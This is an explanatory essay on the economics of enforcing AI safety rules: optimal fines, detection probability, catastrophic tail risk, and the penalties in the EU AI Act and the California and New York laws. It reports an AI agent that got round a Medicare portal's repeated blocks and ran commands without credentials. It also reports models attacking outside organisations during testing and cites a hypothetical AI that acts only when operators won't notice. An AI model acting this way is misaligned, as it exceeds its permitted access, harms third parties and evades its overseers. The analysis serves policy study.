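# Optimal enforcement of AI safety rules under uncertain catastrophic risk

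## What do enforcement and catastrophic tail risk mean for AI?

The economic theory of law enforcement is about how much a government should spend on catching those who break its rules, and how heavily it should punish the ones it catches. The theory goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and took its modern form in a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. The standard advice is to add enforcement until a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents. That suits harms that happen often and have a rough price, such as those from speeding or river pollution. Governments have now begun to write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), partly to prevent harms that are rare or unprecedented, extremely large, impossible to undo, and of unknown probability. Scholars disagree about whether the standard advice still works for these harms.

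### Rules and their enforcement

An AI safety rule gives companies a duty, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, guarding it against theft, or reporting serious incidents to the government. Enforcement is whatever makes companies carry out that duty. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, describes two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents or face civil penalties. The same reporting duty could be enforced with frequent audits and a ruinous fine, or with a small fine and no audits.

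An enforcer chooses three things. The first is strictness, meaning how much testing is enough and which companies have to do it. The second is the probability of detecting a violation, which rises with spending on inspectors, auditors and investigations. The third is the sanction, usually a fine but sometimes prison or the loss of a licence. Together, these make up the enforcement level. Legislatures often set strictness in advance, but a regulator who interprets a phrase like "reasonable care" is also choosing how strict to be.

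Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters, as a first approximation, as much as a certain loss of $100. By that arithmetic, a government could raise fines and spend less on inspectors. Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that detection and penalties are so interchangeable. They cite criminological research for the claim that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity, and infer that money spent on monitoring AI companies may do more good than higher statutory penalties. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a company with a legal department may weigh a large, unlikely fine more rationally than a burglar weighs a long prison sentence.

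In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) argue that whether the government should enforce rules or leave victims to sue depends on who has information about the harm. Victims who know who harmed them will sue. When they don't know, or when the culprit is hard to find, society may need public investigators.

Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish between punishing a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, and punishing the harm if the tank bursts. In principle, both can deter equally well. Punishing the act requires a smaller fine, because the act only sometimes leads to harm, so a company with limited assets is more likely to be able to pay it. But the enforcer must then estimate how much harm the act was likely to cause, rather than measure the harm after a spill.

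### How many inspectors to hire

Marginal analysis means raising a control until the cost of one more unit equals the expected harm that unit prevents. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million is an expected harm of $100,000.

A hypothetical agency checks whether AI companies have secured their models, and each inspector costs $200,000 a year. The figures below are invented, but they show the usual diminishing returns from extra inspectors, because the agency sends its first inspector to the worst sites.

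| Inspector | Expected harm this inspector prevents per year | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 2nd | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 3rd | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 4th | $120,000 | $200,000 | −$80,000 |

The agency should hire three. A staff of four would prevent $1.87 million of harm for $800,000, but the fourth hire would cost more than the harm that hire prevented. Stigler accused real agencies of overlooking this kind of marginal comparison. The US Federal Trade Commission, reporting on its policing of fur and textile labels in fiscal 1966, listed 12,625 plants inspected and 213 cases settled, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $100 a plant, but the average doesn't show whether another inspection would have been worthwhile. Stigler's test was that the last dollar spent on enforcement should yield as much as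 it would elsewhere. A society that applies this test will knowingly leave some violations undetected, because catching the last few would cost more than the harm they do.

Suppose the fourth inspector would also reduce the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe. The hiring decision then depends almost entirely on the size of that reduction, which no one has measured. A reduction of one in a million adds $100,000 to the harm prevented, bringing the total to $220,000, so the agency should hire the inspector. A reduction of one in ten million adds only $10,000, so the agency should not. A reduction of one in ten thousand adds $10 million, and the agency should probably hire dozens of inspectors.

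### Heavy tails, irreversibility and unknown odds

A catastrophic tail risk is a small or unknown probability of a loss far larger than ordinary losses. The "tail" is the far end of a graph that plots possible losses against their probabilities. In a heavy-tailed distribution, probability falls so slowly as losses grow that extreme losses can account for most of the average, or even make it infinite. A windscreen insurer can predict next year's claims from this year's because even the most expensive windscreen costs only a few times the usual price. An earthquake insurer, however, may pay out little for thirty years and then pay more for one earthquake than it did in all those years combined.

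An average loss can be infinite. Suppose a loss of $1 million has a probability of 1/2, a loss of $2 million a probability of 1/4, a loss of $4 million a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $500,000 to the average, so the sum grows without limit. If each doubling of the loss instead cuts its probability to a third, starting from 2/3, the average is $2 million. Whether the average is finite therefore depends on how fast the probabilities of very large losses fall, and there are hardly any observations of such losses.

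Irreversible harm is harm that no later spending can undo. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is worth more where harm is hard to reverse, and give the example of election interference, since voters cannot "un-vote". But they caution that prevention requires predicting the harm, and rules based on a prediction may turn out too broad. A government that responds after the event can learn from what happened, but this does little for the people already harmed.

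A decision-maker faces risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. They face ambiguity, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty, when they don't know those probabilities, like a captain sailing into uncharted water with no record of how often ships sink there.

Heavy tails, irreversibility and ambiguity often turn up together in discussions of AI, but they are separate properties. A day-long blackout across a continent would be hugely expensive, but power would be restored. Road deaths are irreversible, yet statisticians can forecast next year's number fairly closely. The first users of a new phone app face ambiguity about its faults but very little danger. Each property also causes a different problem for an enforcer. Heavy tails make past losses a poor guide to the average, and irreversibility removes the chance to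 compensate or try again. Ambiguity leaves the enforcer without the probability required for the inspector calculation.

### Which AI harms are catastrophic

Most harms from AI are ordinary in this sense. Curl and Rozenshtein sort them into six kinds: disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic disruption, security threats and psychological harm. Many of these recur, and courts can put a rough price on some of them. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that copied billions of images from social media without consent, settled one set of privacy claims for $50 million. Ordinary harms can still be serious and irreversible. Several lawsuits, for example, allege that chatbots contributed to the suicides of teenagers. But the loss in each case is limited, and as cases accumulate, a regulator can learn how often such harms occur and what prevents them.

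Two of the main kinds of catastrophe that people fear from AI are misuse that causes mass casualties and the failure of critical systems. AI may make it easier for people outside any government to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that software for discovering drugs can also help to design chemical weapons. Critical systems, such as water, power or transport, may fail after their operators have handed control to AI.

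The remaining fear is that humans will lose control of AI. Kolt gives the example of an AI system told to cut energy use at water treatment plants. It might cut off the plants' power because nobody specified the goal properly, or learn to shut plants down only when the human operators won't notice. In the extreme case, AI more capable than people pursues aims that conflict with theirs, and humanity dies out. Tokson (2024) takes this possibility seriously in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*.

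Kolt calls all of these events "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. The label fits loosely, since specialists have been describing some of these events for years. The events also differ from each other. Engineers can usually repair a failed power grid, and past blackouts offer some evidence about the next one, but human extinction is irreversible and has no precedent.

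The same technology can have both ordinary and catastrophic uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company patch them, a thief steal card numbers, or a hostile state attack a power grid. A regulator usually cannot forbid the catastrophic use without affecting the others.

### A small breach in Australia

An incident in June 2026 shows that the size of a harm may be a poor measure of the danger behind it. OpenAI had set an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics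 portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal repeatedly blocked it, but it found a way around the blocks. It got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of the program files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". The agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Marles criticised the delay in reporting much more harshly. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal,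 on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff began to deal with it almost 36 hours later. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, describes gaps in the country's cyber defences and oversight.

Detection seems to have depended on the company that would face any sanction, which is a problem for an enforcer. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia knew of the intrusion before the email arrived. It is also hard to choose here between punishing the harm and punishing the dangerous act. A fine equal to the harm done would be close to zero. A fine for giving an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet should reflect all the systems such an agent might have broken into, including some that hold things much more dangerous than spending figures.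 Polinsky and Shavell warn that the expected harm of an act can be hard to calculate, and nobody has a good estimate for this one.

One breach can't show how often agents do this or how bad the worst instance would be, and a human hacker could presumably have exploited the same flaw. Still, a model with a harmless task broke through access controls that stood in its way, and its developer appears to have found out weeks later. Loss of control on a larger scale would require both to happen again somewhere more important.

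### Does catastrophe change the numbers or break the method?

On one view, catastrophic tail risk only changes the numbers in the usual calculation. Stigler thought a society would come near the enormous expense of complete enforcement "only in crimes of enormous importance", and an AI catastrophe would surely qualify. The regulator multiplies a very large loss by the best available probability, and therefore hires more inspectors than it would to prevent a lesser harm such as mislabelled fur.

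This view is attractive because it limits how strict the rules should become. Strict rules have drawbacks too, and a regulator who looks only at the danger will never find a reason to stop tightening them. Kolt wants more protection against catastrophe, but he also expects AI to bring large economic and scientific gains, and he warns that heavy restrictions could hold back the tools that would make AI safer. He compares such restrictions to pandemic lockdowns, some of which did harm by reducing access to health care.

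The opposing view is that the method fails because it needs a probability and none exists. Tokson argues that governments have never waited for exact figures before acting on climate change, pandemics or genetic modification. When a new technology carries a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and the odds are uncertain, he would have them use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Kolt would instead keep weighing costs and benefits but give the worst outcomes extra weight. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers maximin a bad guide to most public policy but useful under Knightian uncertainty.

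Accepting that no one can calculate the chance of extinction by AI does not by itself lead to strict rules. Tokson argues for precaution in response to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who also think the chance can't be calculated but conclude that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of it.

Tokson's second argument is in tension with his first. He says experts can estimate the risk by splitting it into steps that have precedents: building an AI more capable than humans, failing to align it with human aims, and the extinction of a species that a more capable one displaces. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the ones before it, gives an estimate of the overall risk. If he is right, the usual calculation is possible and there is less need for maximin.

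But the number may be very imprecise. As an illustration, if the three steps have probabilities of 20, 20 and 25 per cent, the combined probability is 1 per cent. If each figure could be three times too high or three times too low, the combined probability could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 27 per cent. The dispute over method matters only if different values in that range lead to different enforcement levels, for example if the low end would justify three inspectors and the high end a ban.

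## How does the standard economic model set enforcement?

In the inspector example, we assumed that more inspectors mean less harm. Economists explain this by deterrence. Inspectors make violations less profitable, so fewer companies commit them. The standard model therefore starts with what a company could gain by breaking a rule.

Bentham worked out much of the logic in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A punishment deters only if it outweighs the profit of the offence. The profit is usually more certain and more immediate than the punishment, so the legislator must make the punishment larger to compensate, though no larger than necessary. Some critics objected that people driven by passion do not calculate. Bentham answered that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others. A company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard presumably calculates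 more exactly than most.

Economists then largely neglected the subject until 1968, when Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, asked "how many offenses should be permitted". His answer was the number that minimises the sum of three costs: the net damage from offences, the expense of catching offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Fines keep the third cost low because somebody else receives what the offender loses, whereas prison harms the prisoner and also uses taxpayers' money. Stigler described the goal as the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford".

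### The best fine

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives a compact version of the model. Suppose first that the regulator catches every violation. Let g be a firm's gain from violating the rule, h the harm the violation does, and f the fine. The firm violates the rule if g is greater than f.

Social welfare in this model is the firm's gain g minus the harm h. The fine f isn't counted, because it only moves money from the firm to the government. A violation makes society better off only if g is greater than h, and a regulator can limit violations to those cases by setting f = h. If the fine were lower, some firms would commit violations that do more harm than good, and if it were higher, some would spend more on a precaution than the harm it prevents. The regulator doesn't need to know g, since each firm knows its own gain and compares it with the fine.

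Now suppose the regulator catches a violation only with probability p. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average outcomes, violates if its gain g exceeds the expected fine, pf. To make the expected fine equal the harm, the regulator sets f = h/p. If it catches one violation in five, the fine should be five times the harm. If imposing each fine also costs the government k, the best fine is h/p + k, because the offender caused that cost too.

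The standard model also applies when a violation creates only a chance of harm. Polinsky and Shavell let h stand for the expected harm in such cases, and nearly all their results carry over. The model already covers leaking tanks and speeding drivers, most of whom hurt nobody, so uncertainty about whether an AI catastrophe will happen is not by itself a reason to reject the model.

For example, an AI developer might save $40 million by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, so the expected harm h is $100 million, and society is better off if the developer pays for the safeguard. If the regulator would detect the violation with probability 0.2, the formula gives a fine of $500 million. The expected fine is then $100 million, which is more than the developer would save, so it complies.

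If the law caps the fine at $50 million, the expected fine falls to $10 million and the developer skips the safeguard, for an average net gain of $30 million. The regulator could then restore deterrence only by raising the detection probability, p, to at least 0.8. In general, the lowest detection probability that deters a firm is g/f, its gain divided by the fine.

| Fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | What a developer saving $40 million does |
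|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | $100 million | Complies |
| $50 million | 20% | $10 million | Violates |
| $50 million | 80% | $40 million | Complies, but only just |
| $500 million | 8% | $40 million | Complies, but only just |

A detection probability of 0.8 is hard to reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching any given deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32 per audit. Over three annual audits it rises to 0.686, and by the same arithmetic it would take five to pass 0.8. The paper recommends making each check more accurate, or aiming checks where deficiencies are likely, rather than hiring more auditors. A developer that expects five years of audits may well comply from the start, but if it doesn't comply, the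 safeguard could be missing for several years before anyone notices.

Some economic work on AI leaves this problem out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the provider of an AI model and the firms that build on it, and finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. It assumes perfect enforcement (p = 1 in the notation above), so a regulator can't use these results to decide how much to spend on finding violations.

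### Why some violations go undeterred

Stigler pointed out that larger fines can replace inspectors. Becker had already noticed that if offenders are risk-neutral and fines have no limit, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine with a detection probability close to zero.

There is always a limit, of course. Call the largest possible fine w, which in Polinsky and Shavell is everything the offender owns. The regulator should set the fine at w and then decide how much detection to buy. Let c(p) be the cost of detecting violations with probability p, and let z be the density of gains, which describes how many firms stand to gain each possible amount. Firms with gains above pw violate, and the rest comply. Welfare is the total of g − h over all the firms that violate, minus c(p). Differentiating with respect to p and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best p:

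(h − pw) × w × z(pw) = c′(p)

The right-hand side, c′(p), is the cost of a little more detection, and the left-hand side is its benefit. A small increase in p raises the expected fine by w times that increase, and z(pw) measures how many firms are at the threshold where a slightly higher expected fine makes them comply. Each firm that switches to compliance prevents harm h but gives up savings of pw, so the net benefit per firm is h − pw.

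More detection always costs money, so the right-hand side is positive and h must be greater than pw. The expected fine at the best p is therefore lower than the harm, which economists call underdeterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, were the first to prove this. If the regulator set pw equal to h, firms at the threshold would have gains almost equal to the harm they do. Society would lose almost nothing by letting them violate and would save money on inspectors. The regulator should therefore lower p until the extra harm matches the savings.

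An industry of 100 developers shows the size of the effect. Their savings from skipping the safeguard are spread evenly between zero and $200 million, with one developer for every $2 million. The harm from each violation is still $100 million, the maximum fine is $500 million, and each percentage point of detection costs $10 million. A detection probability of 20 per cent would make the expected fine equal the harm, but the optimal probability is 19.2 per cent, which gives an expected fine of $96 million. Raising it from 19.2 to 20 per cent would cost $8 million and deter two more developers, whose savings average $98 million each. Their compliance would prevent $200 million in harm but forgo $196 million in savings, a net gain to society of $4 million before the cost of enforcement.

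That adjustment is tiny, but the regulator in this example would accept fifty violations even if detection cost nothing. Fifty of the developers would each save more than $100 million by skipping the safeguard, and in this model they should skip it. Together they would save $7.5 billion and cause $5 billion of expected harm. But if the risks are independent, the fifty violations also create a roughly 5 per cent chance of at least one $100 billion catastrophe. A regulator who judges only by averages would call this a good outcome, but many people would disagree.

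### Should the violator's gain count?

Leaving the firms' savings out of the sum could avoid that conclusion. Stigler doubted that offenders' gains belong there, and asked what evidence there is that society values the pleasure someone takes in murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell reply that excluding the gains would mainly make more deterrence optimal, possibly complete deterrence. Stigler's objection is less convincing for AI safeguards than for arson, because a developer that skips safeguards frees engineers and computers that could do something useful elsewhere.

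In many cases, though, the savings will never exceed the harm. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studied such acts, including tax evasion. Society would like to deter all of them, but catching enough offenders to do so may cost more than it is worth. If detection is cheap enough, complete deterrence can be the best policy. For example, if no developer could save more than $40 million by skipping the safeguard, an expected fine of $40 million would deter every developer. With a maximum fine of $500 million, the regulator would need a detection probability of only 0.08.

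This case matters for AI because the regulator needs to know less. Setting the fine at h/p requires an estimate of the harm, whereas matching the expected fine to the largest saving requires only an estimate of the safeguard's cost, which engineers and accountants can supply, and confidence that the harm is larger. This rule is close to Bentham's original test, which compared the punishment with the profit. The regulator would still need some idea of h to decide whether the inspectors are worth paying for, but a rough estimate might be enough.

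### Why fines stay below the maximum

Governments rarely fine offenders everything they own, and economists have found several reasons why they shouldn't. Becker thought juries might refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Another reason is risk aversion, which makes a small chance of a ruinous fine worse for an offender than losing the average amount for certain. In one of Kaplow's numerical examples, where offenders are risk-averse and detection quickly becomes expensive, the best fine is 9.84, below the maximum of about 11.9. Risk aversion probably matters less for a large developer than for an individual, because shareholders who own many companies can spread the risk of a fine. Stigler argued that if a small offence already carries the maximum penalty, there is no additional penalty to deter a large one.

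Polinsky and Shavell add that a single inspection often uncovers several kinds of violation. An auditor who visits an AI company may find sloppy record-keeping as well as a missing safeguard. If the regulator needs to detect missing safeguards with a probability of 0.2, the same inspections detect record-keeping lapses with that probability at no extra cost. The appropriate fine for a lapse that does $1 million of harm is then $5 million, so the regulator doesn't need to threaten the company with bankruptcy over it.

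A more dangerous violation should often bring both a larger fine and more inspections. Becker pointed out that when the government chooses both the punishment and the probability of detection, an offence that does more damage justifies raising both. Bentham's rule that less certain punishments should be more severe applies when the probability of detection is fixed. In American data on seven felonies, Becker found that the more serious crimes had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

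Actual corporate penalties look low by this standard. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that fines on American companies averaged 33 per cent of the harm done, although the estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Since authorities don't catch every violation, the expected fine would have been an even smaller share of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell also put the expected fine for a drunk driver at $12.82 and the expected harm at $47.77, in 1986 dollars.

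Companies respond to the probability of being caught as they perceive it, which may differ from the true one. If they take a year to notice that inspections have become more frequent, the extra inspectors will deter few violations that year. Companies may also doubt that the regulator will keep inspecting once violations have become rare. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an enforcer that cannot commit to a monitoring policy in advance. In that model, a higher penalty reduces violations if the enforcer uses its data under the best policy, but may not otherwise. A new AI regulator has no record for companies to judge it by, so its first few inspections and fines may have an outsized effect on what they expect.

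### Strict and fault-based sanctions

Under a strict rule, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a fault-based rule, it pays only if it fell short of a required standard. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm can either dump waste, causing harm h, or haul it to a disposal site at cost g. The firm pays h whenever it dumps under a strict rule, but under a fault-based rule it pays h only if it dumped when hauling would have cost less than the harm. Under both rules, the firm hauls the waste when doing so costs society less than dumping.

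The government needs more information to enforce a fault-based rule than a strict one. Under a strict rule, it must measure the harm. Under a fault-based rule, it must also know what the precaution would have cost the firm, to decide whether skipping it was reasonable. A duty to test models before release is fault-based in this sense, so someone has to work out how much testing is worth its cost.

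Fault-based rules also charge nothing for the harm that remains after someone complies. A driver who meets the emissions standard pays nothing for the remaining pollution, and so drives too much. Similarly, the penalty gives a developer that passes every required test no reason to consider the remaining danger when it decides how many models to train. Polinsky and Shavell think this weakness matters more when the expected harm is greater. Fault-based rules also give people too little reason to take precautions that the standard leaves out. If the rule requires a factory to install a filter but nobody can check how well the factory cleans it, the factory will clean it too little.

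A fault-based penalty, however, can be very large and still rarely be imposed, because most firms will meet the standard. This is an advantage if the penalty is prison or if firms are risk-averse, but it shrinks when the authorities make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear 20 per cent of the violators they investigate and punish 5 per cent of the compliant firms they investigate. Both errors weaken deterrence, the second because a firm gains less by complying if it may be fined anyway. The expected fine for violating then exceeds the expected fine for complying by only 75 per cent of pf, so the $500 million fine in the safeguard example would have to rise to about $667 million. Firms may also take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault.

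### Punishing the violation or the harm

A regulator can use the model to compare fines for a dangerous act with fines for the harm that may follow. If Polinsky and Shavell's substandard tank has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage, the owner faces the same incentive from a certain $1 million fine for using it as from a $10 million fine if it ruptures. With certain detection, the government could give the AI developer the same incentive by fining it $100 million for skipping the safeguard or $100 billion after a catastrophe.

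Few companies could pay the second amount. But a government that fines only after harm occurs can let the developer estimate the risk, and the developer probably knows the model best. A government that fines the violation must estimate for itself whether skipping the safeguard adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If detection is certain, the best fine is $100 million in the first case and $1 million in the second.

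### Assumptions that a catastrophe strains

The derivation assumes that h is finite and known. In the safeguard example, the developer should pay the $40 million only if the safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,500. If the reduction is 1 in 10,000, h is $10 million and a regulator following the model should let the developer skip the safeguard. If losses are so heavy-tailed that expected harm is infinite, no one could set a fine of h/p. Using expected harm also assumes that society considers a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. When Polinsky and Shavell allow people to be risk-averse, they assume that everyone insures against the harm at a fair price. An insurer can't offer that cover against an event that would bankrupt both it and its customers.

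In the model, deterrence also depends on the firm's ability to pay. Low wealth w weakens deterrence however large the harm h is, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of any company. Polinsky and Shavell would add prison once the fine has taken all of an offender's wealth, but even a life sentence is a limited penalty.

Sanctions imposed after the harm cannot deter a developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy the courts or kill everyone, because no one could impose them. In the formula, p should include the chance that a working government remains to collect the fine, and the necessary fine grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Sanctions for the violation itself avoid this problem because the government imposes them before any catastrophe occurs.

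Finally, marginal analysis works best when the regulator can correct its mistakes. A city that hires too few litter wardens will see more litter and can hire more wardens, but a regulator that sets p too low for a catastrophic risk may see nothing unusual. If fifty developers each add an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, there is still about a 95 per cent chance that no disaster happens, in which case the regulator's record will look the same as if all fifty had complied.

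## Do the penalties in present AI laws deter?

A developer that would save $40 million by skipping a safeguard will comply only if its expected fine is at least that large. Laws in the European Union, California and New York now set maximum fines for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EU's maximum could deter a large company from skipping the safeguard, but the other two are too low to do so even if the authorities caught every violation.

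### What the laws provide

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) that pose "systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce the risk. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" (wording as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The sanction is fault-based, because the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

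Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce its demands for information. It can request documents under *Article 91*, and if they are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model under *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this testing to include access to the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Commission can also make the provider switch off its logs so that the company can't see what the inspectors are testing.

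California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The statute does not give California a power like the Commission's to test a model.

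New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office with power to make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that, before the law's effective date, legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. California had also considered higher penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares that law with an earlier bill, which had penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

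### Which maximum fines pass the test?

The table shows the lowest detection probability at which each maximum fine deters, which is the $40 million saving divided by the fine. The calculations assume a single violation, hypothetical turnovers and an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro.

| Law and assumed turnover | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU, $400 billion | $12 billion | 0.33% |
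| EU, $20 billion | $600 million | 6.7% |
| EU, $2 billion | $60 million | 67% |
| EU, $400 million | $17 million | Above 100% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | Above 100% |
| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | Above 100% |

Those fines alone cannot deter a company from taking the saving, because that would require a detection probability above 100 per cent. The EU's maximum fine is too small to deter when turnover is below about $1.33 billion, so a small company with a dangerous model faces a lower maximum than a conglomerate with the same model. In California, the attorney general would have to prove forty separate violations to reach $40 million.

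Under California's SB 53, a developer that skips a safeguard breaks the law only if the safeguard was in its own published framework, or if it misleads people about what it did. It can therefore avoid the penalty by promising less, although it must publish a justification when it makes a material change to the framework.

The EU figures are also optimistic, because detection does not guarantee a fine. The Commission must prove at least negligence and hear the company's defence, and the EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine. Polinsky and Shavell account for this by multiplying the probability of detection by the probability that an investigation ends in a fine. If half of investigations do, the $20 billion company must face a 13 per cent chance of detection to be deterred, instead of 6.7 per cent. If the Commission also typically imposes a fifth of the maximum fine, the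 required chance rises to 67 per cent.

### What a violation costs besides the fine

Losing access to a market could cost a company more than any fine. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can block a model before opening formal proceedings. If the $20 billion company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a three-month ban on its models could cost it up to $1 billion in revenue, against a maximum fine of $600 million. A ban can also prevent harm by a company that fines have failed to deter, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. But a ban only covers models on the market, so a laboratory that uses a model only internally has no European sales of that model to lose.

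A company that breaks the rules may also lose customers, staff and investors. I expect these losses to matter more than a $1 million penalty, but only if the public finds out about the violation. Private lawsuits under the state laws add little deterrence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private parties cannot sue under that act, and Regulatory Oversight (2025) reports that Californian whistleblowers can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. People who suffer harm can still bring ordinary liability claims.

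### The first European cases

The EU's rules faced their first test within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

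Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined either company over these incidents.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both breaches happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the chance of a fine for such an incident is zero, however large the maximum fine. Developers would then have a legal reason to do their most dangerous work before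 release.

### What regulators can see

Regulators can read what companies publish and test the models on sale, but they know much less about what happens inside a laboratory. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of EU enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about the models. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. A panel of scientists can also raise alerts, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Neither group is likely to see a developer's internal experiments.

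OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach in Australia, and the company then took another 29 days to tell the Australian agency. A 72-hour or 15-day deadline might have removed most of the second delay, but it would not have shortened the first, because those deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident.

Even the second delay might have been legal under California's rules. Most of the state's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024)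 summarises the EU's definition, which also centres on serious harm, such as death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that read aggregated statistics and wrote a test file would probably fall outside both definitions. That is a serious weakness in rules about catastrophe, because most of the evidence a regulator gets will come from near misses.

### Rewarding companies that report themselves

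A regulator that can't see violations can encourage companies to report their own by reducing the fine for those that do. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, so a violator expects to pay $100. If the fine for those who report themselves is $99, violators will report, and deterrence barely falls. The government saves money on investigation and may be able to limit the damage. For the $20 billion company, with a maximum fine of $600 million and a 20 per cent chance of detection, the reduced fine would have to be just under $120 million.

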